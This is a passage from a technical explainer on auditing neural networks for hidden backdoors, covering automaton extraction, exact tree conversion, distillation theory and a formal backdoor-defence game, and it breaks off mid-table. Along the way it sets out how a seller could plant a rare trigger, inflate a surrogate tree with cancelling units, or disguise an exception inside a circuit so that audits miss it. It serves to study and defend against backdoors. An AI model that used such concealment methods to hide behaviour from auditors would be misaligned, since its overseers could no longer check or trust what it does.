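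Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, found a better substitute for recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from each symbol to the next. Their method divides the space of hidden states into regions and treats each region as a state of a second, rougher automaton. It then compares this automaton with the one that L* has proposed:

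1. It follows both automata from the empty string onwards, trying every symbol from each new region it reaches.
2. If the network's answer to a string differs from the proposal's, that string is a counterexample.
3. If two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the proposal, it picks a continuation that the proposal treats differently after each of them, and runs the network on both extended strings.
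4. If the proposal is wrong about either one, the method has found a counterexample. Otherwise the region contains hidden states that behave differently, so the method splits the region and starts the comparison again.

The strings "(" and "(()" both leave one bracket open, so the network's hidden states after them may well fall in the same region. But the three-state automaton above rejects every string that starts with "(()". Adding ")" to both strings gives "()" and "(())". The automaton rejects "(())" and the network accepts it, so comparing hidden states with the automaton's states has led to a counterexample that random sampling would rarely produce.

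The method uses the network's hidden states to choose where to search, as in white-box extraction, and checks each candidate counterexample against the network's output, as in black-box extraction. Every counterexample it reports is therefore genuine.

### The bracket experiment

Weiss and colleagues trained two recurrent networks, of the standard types GRU and LSTM, to recognise balanced brackets with the letters a to z scattered among them. Each network had about 44,600 to 44,800 training strings, nested up to 11 deep, and classified all of them correctly. The researchers then ran L* for 400 seconds on each network, once with their guided search and once with random sampling:

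| Network and search | Agreement with network | Deepest nesting handled | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, guided | 99.98% | 8 | 10 |
| GRU, random | 87.12% | 2 | 2 |
| LSTM, guided | 99.98% | 8 | 9 |
| LSTM, random | 94.19% | 3 | 3 |

On the GRU network, the random sampler took 32.6 seconds to find its second and last counterexample, "(()i)ma". About one in 22,000 random strings of that length has balanced brackets nested two deep. The guided search found "(())" in 1.2 seconds and took less than ten seconds for each further level of nesting, up to eight. About one in 10^23 strings of 16 symbols is balanced and nested eight deep, which makes such strings far rarer than the loan network's trigger is among applications.

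The agreement figures come from the networks' training strings, which contain many nested brackets. Uniformly random strings very rarely contain balanced brackets nested more than two deep, so even the poor automata might have scored close to 100% on random strings.

Deep nesting is still part of the rule that the networks were meant to learn, but the ninth counterexample from the GRU network was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted. Random sampling never found such a string. The next automaton no longer described balanced brackets to any fixed depth. The fault had therefore entered the surrogate, which shows that extraction doesn't always drop rare behaviour.

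Another of their experiments is closer to an auditor's situation. An LSTM network had learned to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters in between, and it made no errors on 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed an automaton for exactly this rule. An auditor who stopped there would have had a surrogate with no sign of the network's error. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network also accepted "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5.

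A third network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, again with perfect training and test scores. The guided search found in 1.6 seconds that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample beyond the one the researchers had supplied at the start.

Nobody planted these faults, and they seem to occur across groups of similar inputs. The email network also accepted "2hs.net" and "5x.nem", for example. The search needed to find only one such input to expose the problem, but a planted trigger can affect far fewer inputs.

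### Stopping too early and growing too large

The search ends when the two automata agree with each other, which doesn't prove that either agrees with the network. In one LSTM experiment, the method accepted a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language. The three automata extracted in that group agreed with their networks on an average of about 93% of random strings. If the other two were nearly perfect, as their sizes suggest, the two-state automaton agreed with its network on only about 80%.

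The risk is greatest at the start, when both automata reflect only very short strings. Weiss and colleagues therefore begin by splitting the hidden states into many regions, as many as 1,024. In the extended version of the paper, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) tested the method with a much smaller first split and without the random strings they otherwise check before accepting an automaton. In most settings, the method accepted the first automaton proposed. They also found that random sampling alone was enough for the seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark, so success on those languages is little evidence of how the method handles rare behaviour.

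If the search doesn't stop early, the automaton may keep growing. The automaton for the digit task had 118 states when time ran out, and one for a network that recognised simple lists had 441. Both matched their networks on every training string, but few people could read a 441-state automaton and notice an odd transition. For the email network, the last automaton had 134 states and was hardly better than chance on the training strings. An auditor can at least learn from a failed extraction that the network has learned something more complicated than its intended rule.

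Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, show that an extracted automaton can score almost perfectly on sampled strings and still disagree with the network on many others. Their method, which won a competition for extracting simple models, relies only on queries and uses the current automaton to choose test strings. For one network, they extracted an 18-state automaton with an error rate of 0.0002% on unseen validation strings. A stronger search still found many counterexamples, and the automaton grew substantially. They extracted two automata from another network, one with 200 states and an error rate of 0.12%, the other with 7,708 states and an error rate of 0.075%. They found no meaningful structure for a third network.

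How well extraction works also depends on how the network was trained. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, found that extraction worked better if training continued after the network had already learned its language perfectly, because the extra training compressed the hidden states. A seller who controls the training has no reason to compress them this way.

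### Transformers and language-model agents

A transformer has no hidden state that it updates at each symbol, so Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and extracted the automaton from that network. The automaton's agreement with the original transformer was 100% on 8 of 16 languages, but between 69% and 76% on four of the five languages that the transformer had failed to learn. The intermediate network is a serious weakness for an auditor, because if it doesn't learn the transformer's trigger, the trigger is lost before the search for counterexamples begins.

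In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) extracted machines directly from transformers, without the intermediate network. They ran a transformer on each string from the beginning and used its activations just before the output in place of a hidden state. Their transformers had one layer and were only 16 numbers wide. When a transformer had learned its language, the method recovered the correct machine. It also showed that transformers trained only on valid strings often lacked a state for strings that had already broken the language's rules.

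Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method is faithful for transformers that have learned their language. Their results for parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, show that it can be unfaithful when a transformer has not. The three parity transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. For two of them, the method returned the correct two-state parity machine in under a quarter of a second. But near the end of 100-symbol strings, the extracted machines agreed with their transformers only about half the time, as expected by chance. The search had evidently stopped before reaching strings long enough to reveal the transformers' mistakes, so the extracted machines seemed to match them perfectly.

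Recent work applies parts of the loop to language-model agents. In *CEDAR* (2026), a language model answers membership queries about which sequences of actions would carry out an instruction, and running the resulting plan supplies the counterexamples. Learning stops when the plan succeeds and no counterexample appears within a fixed budget, so it can miss rarer failures. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds compact state machines from records of agents' actions and suggests using them for safety audits. That method takes milliseconds, but it doesn't search for counterexamples, and the machine can't include a trigger that never occurred in the records.

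*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) uses proof instead of search. It extracts state graphs from trained controllers that do arithmetic or simulate Turing machines (idealised computers), and presents proofs by GPT-6 Astra that the recovered algorithms are correct for inputs of any length. The proofs match each extracted state to a phase of the intended algorithm, check that every permitted step preserves this match, and extend the result to runs of any length by induction. An auditor would need a precise statement of the intended algorithm to do the same. The extraction of the graph from the network also relies partly on samples. In one example, the evidence that the graph is stable is that it stopped changing after 23 sampled runs.

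### A trigger that works like a lock

Intermediate signs of progress guided the searches that succeeded. Each extra level of brackets was a small step from the last, and the hidden states changed along the way. The loan network's answers show no such progress toward its trigger, because an application that matches 15 of the 16 secret values gets the same decision as one that matches none.

Suppose the auditor already has the ordinary rule T and even knows which 16 inputs the trigger uses. There are 65,536 possible patterns. Angluin's argument for hidden strings applies directly: imagine a seller who hasn't settled on a pattern yet, gives T's answer to every query and crosses off the pattern that the auditor has just tried. While at least two patterns remain, all the answers so far are consistent with either. In the worst case, then, the auditor needs

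2^16 − 1 = 65,535 queries

to be certain of the pattern.

Choosing each query in the light of earlier answers doesn't help. Until the first hit, every answer is the one T would give, so even the best strategy amounts to working through a fixed list of applications. If the seller picked the pattern at random, a list of q applications contains a hit with probability at most q/2^16. A 95% chance of a hit therefore takes at least 62,000 planned queries, compared with about 196,000 random ones, and each further input in the trigger doubles both numbers.

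Adaptive queries become very useful once the auditor has found one triggered application. The auditor can change each of its 40 values in turn and compare the network's answer with T's. If the two agree again after a change, that value belongs to the trigger. Forty more queries therefore reveal the whole trigger, whereas an auditor using only random samples needed about ten triggered applications to find it.

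A correct answer to a single equivalence query would provide that first hit, because a correct reply to whether the network equals T would have to include a triggered application. Angluin makes a similar point about hidden strings, which one query of a more powerful kind would reveal. But answering such a query is difficult, because the auditor needs more than the network's outputs to do it.

Suppose the trigger detector is a single hidden unit that computes

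max(0, m − 15),

where m is the number of secret values that the application matches. Its output is zero unless all 16 match. But the quantity inside the brackets rises by 1 with each additional match. An auditor who can read it needs only 41 runs, one for an arbitrary application and one for each of its 40 values changed on its own. If changing a value raises the sum, the new value is part of the trigger. If it lowers the sum, the old one was, and if nothing happens, the input is irrelevant.

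The method of Weiss and colleagues might still miss a lock in a recurrent network. A network that reads the secret values one at a time has to keep some record of the match so far in its hidden states. However, the method splits a region only when the proposal puts two of the region's strings in different states, and T doesn't distinguish between partial matches. Unless the large first split happens to separate them, the search won't use that record. A search that split regions more readily could extend the match one value at a time, with at most two tries for each, but it would have many more regions to explore.

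Training is unlikely to produce a single-unit detector like the one above. The count would probably be spread over many units that also respond to irrelevant inputs, and a cryptographic backdoor can hide the signal even from someone who has the weights.

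## When can a network be converted exactly, and at what size?

An exact conversion rewrites a network's weights as a tree or rule list that gives the same answer on every possible input, so it can't lose a trigger. A search for counterexamples can stop before it reaches a trigger, and an approximate tree may be fitted to data that never contain one. The difficulty with exact conversion is that the resulting tree or rule list can be very large.

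### One formula per region

Most exact methods work on networks built from ReLU units. Such a unit puts its sum z through the function

max(0, z).

The unit is "on" if z is positive and "off" otherwise. Once we know which units are on for a given input, the network becomes simple. Units that are off contribute nothing, and units that are on pass along a weighted sum. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so the whole network reduces to one formula,

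w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + c,

and a loan network would approve the application if the result is positive. The same formula holds for every input that switches on the same units. These inputs form a linear region.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of a linear region in earlier papers. Conversion depends on the one they call an activation region, the set of inputs that share one on/off pattern of the hidden units. A network with k hidden units has at most 2^k of these regions, and usually fewer, because no input produces some of the patterns. Different regions can also share a formula. One of their example networks has six hidden units, so 64 patterns are conceivable, but only seven occur, and the network uses only three formulas.

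### EC-DT and a conversion by hand

Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, turned these regions into a decision tree with a method called EC-DT. The tree has one level for each hidden unit, which tests whether that unit is on. For a unit in the first layer, the test is whether a weighted sum of the inputs is positive. For a unit in a later layer, EC-DT first sets the units that are off along the current path to zero, so the test again depends on a weighted sum of the original inputs. Each leaf holds the formula for its pattern of on and off units. EC-DT then deletes any path whose conditions contradict each other.

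Their worked example is a network with two hidden units that computes XOR. One way to build such a network is

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

output = h₁ + h₂.

There are four on/off patterns to consider:

| h₁ | h₂ | When it happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x₁ is larger | x₁ − x₂ |
| off | on | x₂ is larger | x₂ − x₁ |
| off | off | the inputs are equal | 0 |
| on | on | never | – |

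The exact tree therefore has three leaves:

```
x1 - x2 > 0?  yes -> x1 - x2
              no  -> x2 - x1 > 0?  yes -> x2 - x1
                                   no  -> 0
```

When the inputs are yes/no values coded as 1 and 0, the tree outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. EC-DT succeeds where greedy tree learners fail because it takes its questions from the network's weights, and a single question can combine several inputs.

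Nguyen and colleagues tested EC-DT on 20 problems, using networks with two hidden layers of five units each. It had 100% fidelity on all of them. Ten units allow 1,024 on/off patterns, but the trees averaged between 10 and 110 rules on most problems. On two tasks in which a network steers a simulated sheepdog, they averaged 232 and 282. C5, a conventional tree learner fitted to the same two sets of networks, produced 791 and 1,098 rules, with 94.2% and 92.7% fidelity. An exact tree can therefore be smaller than an approximate one if its tests can combine inputs.

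The unpruned conversion is exact by construction, but *Towards Interpretable ANNs* describes pruning the trees with C5's own method, which evaluates a branch using the examples that reach it. Pruning could therefore remove the branch for a rare trigger. The fidelity scores come from test data or, for the sheepdog, from random situations, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a pruned tree still matches the network everywhere.

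The rules are also hard to read. For a network that recognises human skin from a pixel's colour, one C5 rule requires blue above 92, green at most 157 and red above 231. The corresponding EC-DT rule has 11 conditions, such as

−0.47 × blue + 1.51 × green + 0.04 × red > −5.23.

Later work extended the result to other networks. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that a tree of this type gives the same output as the network on every input and uses these trees to write programs that control an agent. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts controllers that choose the action with the highest score.

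### NN2Rules and the network's mistakes

Rules about individual facts are easier to read than weighted sums. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) extracts such rules exactly from networks whose inputs are categories. For each unit, the method lists the combinations of categories that switch the unit on and the formula that then applies. The method merges these lists layer by layer and drops impossible combinations, such as a tomato that is both red and yellow.

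Their example also has two hidden units and decides whether a tomato is ripe. Let r be 1 for a red tomato and 0 for a yellow one, and let b be 1 for a medium or big tomato and 0 for a small one. After simplification, the network is

h₁ = max(0, 3r + b − 3)

h₂ = max(0, r + b − 1),

and it answers "ripe" if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is at least zero. Both units are on when r and b are both 1, and both are off for every other tomato. The exact rule list therefore has two rules: a tomato is ripe if it is red and medium, or red and big.

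Lal and Mithal then converted networks with two hidden layers of six and three units. They also made a shorter version of each list by dropping the rules that no training example matched. The complete lists have 100% fidelity by construction. The last two columns of the table give the fidelity of the shorter lists on all test inputs and on those that the network got wrong:

| Data set | Possible inputs | Rules in full | Rules kept | Fidelity | Fidelity on network's errors |
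|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admissions | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

Nine hidden units allow at most 512 activation patterns, yet the income network needed 12,802 rules. A rule that tests individual categories can't express a weighted sum, so it may take a great many such rules to replace a single EC-DT-style condition.

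For the nursery network, dropping 38 of 280 rules left overall fidelity at 98.5%, but the list stopped reproducing almost half of the network's mistakes. The percentages for nursery admissions and cars are rough because they correspond to only 32 and 13 errors. Even so, they count against Lal and Mithal's conclusion that the lists can be "safely pruned" for readability, at least for an auditor looking for these mistakes.

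When the shorter list misses one of the network's mistakes, that mistake is always a wrong positive answer, because the lists contain rules only for positive answers and an input that matches no rule counts as negative. In a loan network, such a mistake would be an application that the network approved but should have refused. If the training data contained no triggered applications, the dropped rules would include those for a backdoor that approves them.

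All four data sets have few enough possible inputs that an auditor could run the network on every one. This would have found the same mistakes as the conversion, though the conversion also gives a more compact description.

### How fast the tree grows

With EC-DT, each additional hidden unit can double the size of the tree. Nguyen and colleagues timed the conversion of networks trained on particle physics data. It took 1.94 seconds for 10 hidden units, 34 minutes for 20 and 24 days for 30. Each increase of ten units multiplied the time by about 1,000, so at that rate a network with 40 would take roughly 67 years.

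Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, greatly reduced the resources needed for conversion with a method called RENTT. They extrapolate that it could convert a network with 10,000 hidden units in 3 to 30 minutes but would need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. RENTT also handles networks that process images or sequences. For a sequence, the tree needs a level for every unit at every time step.

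RENTT is fast because it builds only the branches that the training examples use. The tree can't have more leaves than there are training examples, and it is exact only for inputs that share an on/off pattern with one of them. Monke and colleagues note that branches can be added for new patterns, but someone first has to find an input that produces one. The tree could therefore miss a trigger that isn't in the training data.

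The trigger might still leave a trace. Each node of the tree stores the weights for its question, so a unit that detects the trigger would appear as a question with a "no" branch but no "yes" branch. An auditor could examine these one-sided questions and solve for an input that leads to the missing branch. This would be less practical if many units in an honest network also never switch on, or never switch off, in the training data.

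An auditor can't generally work out in advance how large a complete tree would be. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting a network's regions is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so a fast method for all such networks almost certainly doesn't exist. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and many particular networks may be easier.

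A seller could deliberately inflate the tree by adding pairs of identical units to the network and giving the two units in each pair opposite weights in the next layer. The units in a pair cancel out, so the network's answers stay the same, but each pair adds an on/off question that can double the number of branches. Forty pairs could make the tree a trillion times larger. For a network with one hidden layer, the proof by Stargalla and colleagues provides a quick test for such pairs. The test groups the units that switch on or off along the same boundary and checks whether their combined effect still has a bend there. Stargalla and colleagues also show that no fast test of this kind works for all deeper networks, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

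### Parity

Some functions that a small network can compute need an enormous decision tree. The standard example is parity, which is whether a list of yes/no values contains an odd number of yeses. Changing any one value changes the answer, so a tree that tests one value at a time must test all of them before it reaches an answer. For 16 values, it needs 2^16 = 65,536 leaves.

A network with 16 hidden units is enough for the same task. Let y be the number of yeses and let

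h_j = max(0, y − j) for j = 0, 1, …, 15.

The output

h₀ − 2h₁ + 2h₂ − 2h₃ + … − 2h₁₅

rises to 1 at y = 1, returns to 0 at y = 2, and continues to zigzag in this way up to y = 16.

The exact tree for this network is small if its questions can use weighted sums. Unit j is on when y is greater than j, so only 17 of the 65,536 possible on/off patterns occur on yes/no inputs, one for each possible value of y. A program can do the same in one line by adding up the input values and checking whether the total is odd. The size of an exact surrogate depends as much on the form the auditor chooses as on the network.

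The loan network from the first section can be equally compact. Suppose it has one unit for each of T's eight leaves, which is on only if the leaf's three conditions hold, and the single-unit detector from the previous section, which is on only if all 16 secret values match. Two more units combine T's answer with the detector's output in the same way as the XOR network above. The network then has 11 hidden units and 2,048 conceivable patterns, but only 16 occur on real applications, two for each leaf (with and without the trigger). A single test in the exact tree checks whether more than 15 of the 16 values match, which makes the trigger easy to see, though a trained network is unlikely to be this simple.

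### Networks that contain a small tree

Building every region is wasteful if the network really computes something simple. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, asks when an algorithm can find that simple description quickly. The theory starts from a definition called PAC-distillation, short for "probably approximately correct". The algorithm receives the network f itself, including its weights, and a random sample of inputs from an unknown distribution D. It has to return a surrogate g from a chosen class, such as small decision trees. The surrogate's error is

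error(g) = Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D,

and the algorithm succeeds if, whatever D is,

Pr[error(g) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

The error is one minus the fidelity, so it is an average over D. On uniformly distributed applications, T without the trigger has an error of 2^−16, so it satisfies the definition for any ε that a practical audit is likely to use.

Boix-Adserà proves that if a type of network can be distilled to arbitrary accuracy, a number of samples proportional to log(1/δ)/ε is enough to reach error ε with probability 1 − δ, and that this bound is tight. If the constant of proportionality is 1, an error of 2^−16 with 95% confidence takes about 196,000 samples, the same number that gives an auditor a 95% chance of seeing the trigger. The theorem doesn't provide a fast way to build the surrogate from the samples.

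Earlier work that Boix-Adserà cites gives a method for exactly converting a network that depends on only k of its inputs, using only queries. The method identifies those k inputs and records the network's output for each of their 2^k combinations. The loan network depends on at most 23 inputs, seven in T and 16 in the trigger, so the record would have about 8.4 million entries. This is feasible, but an auditor would have to know that no other input matters. If the trigger used all 33 inputs that T leaves free, the record would need an entry for each of the 1.1 trillion possible applications.

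Boix-Adserà's main result for trees uses the weights, because extracting a small tree through queries alone is NP-hard. It assumes that the network computes a decision tree without having been built as one, and that its activations represent the tree's intermediate steps. For the toy lender in the first section, one of these steps is the path "steady income and no missed payment". Write A(x) for a function that is 1 if the applicant x meets every condition on a path and 0 otherwise, and φ(x) for the list of all the hidden units' activations. The assumption is that every path from the root, including those that stop partway, has fixed weights w with

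w · φ(x) = A(x) for every input x.

In other words, a simple weighted sum of the activations reveals whether an applicant is on that path. The size of w also has to stay below a limit. The algorithm then works in two phases:

1. It starts with the empty path and tries adding each possible condition. For each candidate path, it fits a weighted sum of the activations, called a linear probe, to see whether the network represents that path. It extends only the paths that pass.
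2. It combines the paths it has found into the tree that agrees best with the network on sampled inputs.

The search stays manageable because a network with bounded activations can represent only a limited number of paths with weights of bounded size. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, the running time is polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of hidden units, the size of the tree, 1/ε and the bounds on weights and activations. For other distributions, it is also polynomial in 2^r, where r is the depth of the tree. A leaf at depth k receives only a 2^−k share of uniform inputs, so the algorithm can ignore very deep leaves. It can't safely do so under other distributions, because a deep leaf might receive most of the inputs.

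Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks trained to imitate random trees with 100 yes/no inputs and depths from 2 to 5. With its more thorough settings, the algorithm recovered every tree of depth 2, 3 or 4. At depth 5, four of the five extracted trees agreed with their networks on 100% of inputs, to the nearest per cent, and one agreed on 97%. The search tried only about 0.02% of all possible paths. The 3% disagreement is about the share of uniform inputs that one leaf at depth 5 receives.

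A tree is a poor target for a network that repeats the same step many times. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) considers a network that repeats a step l times, where a tree of depth r can describe the step. Writing out all the repetitions as one tree can give a depth of about r^l, and Boix-Adserà's algorithm would then take time exponential in that depth. The paper offers a polynomial-time alternative that keeps the loop, for a restricted type of graph network. A loop also helps with parity, because a program can read one value at a time and reverse its answer at every yes.

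### A leaf at depth 19

In a tree that tests one input at a time, the loan network's triggered applications end up at depth 19, after three tests from T and 16 of the secret values. The search can miss these leaves even if the network satisfies Boix-Adserà's assumption. When the applications are uniformly distributed, cutting a tree with 136 leaves at depth R changes the answer for at most a fraction 136/2^R of them. With an allowed error of 1%, the search can therefore stop at depth 14, five levels above the triggered leaves.

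Under other distributions the algorithm searches to the full depth, but the guarantee requires a lot of computation. The factor 2^r is 8 for T and 524,288 for the tree with the trigger. The proof's limit on the number of candidate paths grows in proportion to 2^(3r), which is 512 for T and about 10^17 for the tree with the trigger, before any other factors. These are upper limits, so a real search could be much quicker.

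The 11-unit loan network also violates the assumption. Its activations represent all of T's paths, because each leaf has its own unit and the activation for a shorter path is the sum of those for the leaves below it. But the algorithm can reach the trigger only through partial matches, starting with T's three conditions and the first secret value. If two applications reach the same leaf of T and differ only in that value, and both have at least one other secret value wrong, the detector is off for both. No other unit in the first layer takes the secret values as input, so every activation is the same for both applications and no weighted sum can distinguish them.

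The probe for this fourth condition fails, so the search drops the path and the algorithm returns T. The auditor could not tell from the result that the assumption was false. A network that kept a separate record of every partial match would meet the assumption, but a seller has no reason to build one.

EC-DT would find the trigger in this network because it uses the detector's weights directly. It can also find the trigger in larger networks if the auditor already has one triggered application. EC-DT can run the network on that application, note which units are on and write down the single rule that applies, without building the whole tree. Nguyen and colleagues report that this takes an average of 0.0035 seconds on their ten-unit networks. The rule has about one condition per hidden unit, so its length grows in proportion to the number of units rather than doubling with each one.

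## Would an auditor see the trigger in a faithful surrogate?

Suppose an auditor has converted the loan network exactly and holds the full 136-leaf tree instead of the 8-leaf tree T. The full tree contains the backdoor, but nothing labels it as one. The auditor still has to distinguish it from the long branches that an honest network's tree can also have for unusual but legitimate cases. How hard this is depends a great deal on whether the surrogate is a tree or a program.

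### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. They fix a class of functions with yes/no answers, such as all decision trees with at most 136 leaves. The game then has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from the class.
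2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but it may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

The defender sees the complete description of the function and can sample more inputs from the distribution, but never sees the other function. Guessing wins half the time. A class is defendable if some method almost always wins, whatever the attacker does.

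In the loan example, f computes T, f* is the backdoored version, and ε is 2^−16. The defender has an easier job than an auditor who inspects a network before the bank buys it, because the defender is given one application and only has to decide whether it triggers a backdoor. A bank could run this test on each application as it arrives. Christiano and colleagues chose this version of the problem because earlier work had shown that detecting a backdoor from the model alone can be infeasible.

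The random draw in step 2 makes defence possible. If the bank had asked for T plus a fraud check that refuses one exact pattern of 16 values, a dishonest seller could leave out the check and deliver a network that computes plain T. The tampered network would then be simpler than the one the bank asked for, and an auditor who extracted it perfectly would see a clean 8-leaf tree. Nobody can tell from two functions that differ on a few inputs which one came first, so an attacker who can choose the trigger can use either as the original. This trick almost always fails when the trigger is drawn at random after the attacker has committed to f, because the draw will almost never land on the fraud pattern.

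The game is easier for the defender than the bank's situation in one way, since a real seller can choose the pattern freely. But it is also harder, because the game's attacker chooses the distribution of inputs too. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) fixes the distribution but lets the attacker choose particular inputs, and concludes that the two settings can't be ranked by difficulty.

### How rare the trigger has to be

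If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on ε and the class's VC dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning "yes" and "no" to them, some function in the class gives exactly those answers. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For instance, trees with 8 leaves have a VC dimension of at least 8, because a tree can send eight inputs to eight different leaves, and each leaf can have either label.

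Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning lies between

1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2,

except that it never falls below 1/2. The defender can therefore win reliably only if ε is small compared with 1/d.

There are fewer than 2^1,125 decision trees with 136 leaves over 40 yes/no inputs. Shattering d inputs takes at least 2^d different functions, so d is at most 1,124 for these trees, and with ε = 2^−16 the defender can win at least 74% of the time. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of weights, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center, where the researchers did this work. If d is a million, an attacker with the same ε can prevent any defender from doing better than random guessing.

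With a longer trigger of 33 secret values instead of 16, ε falls to 2^−33, and the defender can win at least 99.8% of the time even when d is a million. A rarer trigger is harder to find by random sampling, but in this game rarity helps the defender because the attacker can change the function on only a smaller fraction of inputs.

The method behind the lower bound is a kind of surrogate extraction. The defender samples about 1/(5ε) inputs, labels them using the function it received, and uses them to predict the answer for the input in question. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the function's answer, the defender reports a trigger. With ε = 2^−16, each sample has about 13,100 inputs and at most a one-in-five chance of containing any on which f and f* disagree, so most of the predictions come from data unaffected by the backdoor.

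A surrogate that has lost the trigger can still be useful. A bank that has extracted T could run it alongside the network and hold back every application on which the two disagree. In the loan example, this would catch all triggered applications with no false alarms, and the bank wouldn't need to know anything about the trigger. The surrogate has to match the network very closely, though, because one with 97% fidelity would also hold back about 3% of ordinary applications.

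The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time. If an algorithm can learn the class from samples efficiently, meaning in time polynomial in the size of the problem, the defender can use that instead. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable. The converse fails, at least in an idealised model of computation, where Christiano and colleagues construct a class that can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently.

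### The depth of a leaf

Small decision trees are much easier to defend. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender doesn't need to sample or learn anything. It follows the given input to its leaf, counts the different questions on the way, and reports a trigger if there are too many.

The test works because random inputs rarely reach deep leaves, while triggered inputs have to reach one in at least one of the two trees. A leaf at depth k receives a share 2^−k of all inputs, so a tree with s leaves sends at most s × 2^−k of them to leaves at depth k or below. Now suppose that the trigger reaches depth a in the honest tree and depth b in the backdoored one. The two paths together ask about at most a + b inputs, so at least a share 2^−(a+b) of all inputs follow both. The trees disagree on every one of these, and therefore

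2^−(a+b) ≤ ε.

Every leaf of T is at depth 3, so with ε = 2^−16 the triggered application must be at depth 13 or more in any backdoored tree. In the tree with 136 leaves it is at depth 19, so the defender only has to distinguish depth 19 from depth 3.

The formal test rejects an input if 2^−depth ≤ δ/s, where δ is the allowed chance of error, and the proof holds whenever ε < δ²/s². For the loan network, with s = 136, δ must exceed 0.53, which is worse than guessing. The test succeeds on this network only because T is far shallower than a tree of that size could be. For the 33-value trigger, whose tree has 272 leaves, the theorem gives a useful guarantee of about 99.7%.

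An auditor without a suspicious application can use the same idea by reading the deepest leaves first. The backdoored tree has 16 leaves at depth 19. Eight hold the triggered applications, and the other eight hold those that miss only the last secret value. All eight triggered paths end with the same 16 conditions, whatever T would have decided, which a reader would probably find suspicious. But depth alone isn't a sign of tampering, because the theorem allows that an honest tree may have a few very deep leaves, as long as random inputs seldom reach them.

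Real applications also aren't uniformly distributed. The proof requires inputs that are at least independent of one another, and facts about a person usually aren't. Once a tree has narrowed the applicants to 19-year-old students, a dozen more questions about mortgages, pensions and past employers may exclude almost nobody, so a leaf at depth 19 could describe a very common kind of applicant.

### A program with an ordinary-looking exception

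Programs give an attacker more ways to hide an exception than trees do. Christiano and colleagues model programs as circuits, which combine yes/no values through "and", "or" and "not" gates and are about as expressive as neural networks. They prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than random guessing against every attacker who uses moderately sized circuits.

The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes that an efficient program can scramble circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits with the same behaviour. Cryptographers have derived such a scrambler from well-studied assumptions. The attacker in the proof changes the answer on only one input, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win, and only the limit on computing time protects the backdoor.

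A small formula that Thomas Read found shows how an exception can hide without any cryptography. Take the toy lender that approves people with a steady income and no missed payments. Let x₄ be 1 for a steady income and x₃ be 1 for no missed payments, and let x₁ and x₂ be two facts that the lender should ignore. Writing "and" as multiplication, the honest rule is

f = x₃x₄,

and the disguised one is

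f* = ((x₁ or x₄x₂)x₂ or x₄x₃)x₃.

Multiplying out the inner bracket gives x₁x₂ or x₄x₂. Adding the next term and multiplying by x₃ gives

x₁x₂x₃ or x₂x₃x₄ or x₃x₄.

The middle term is redundant, because x₃x₄ is already 1 whenever x₂x₃x₄ is. What remains is

f* = x₁x₂x₃ or x₃x₄.

The two rules therefore differ only on the input 1110, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1 and x₄ is 0. The honest rule refuses this applicant, who has no steady income, but the disguised rule approves them.

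One might hope to catch this input by watching the gates for an unusual combination of values. The table lists the six gates of f*, the two values that each one receives on 1110, and how many of the 16 possible inputs produce the same two values:

| Gate | Values received on 1110 | Inputs with the same values |
|---|---|---|
| A = x₄ and x₂ | 0, 1 | 4 of 16 |
| B = x₁ or A | 1, 0 | 6 of 16 |
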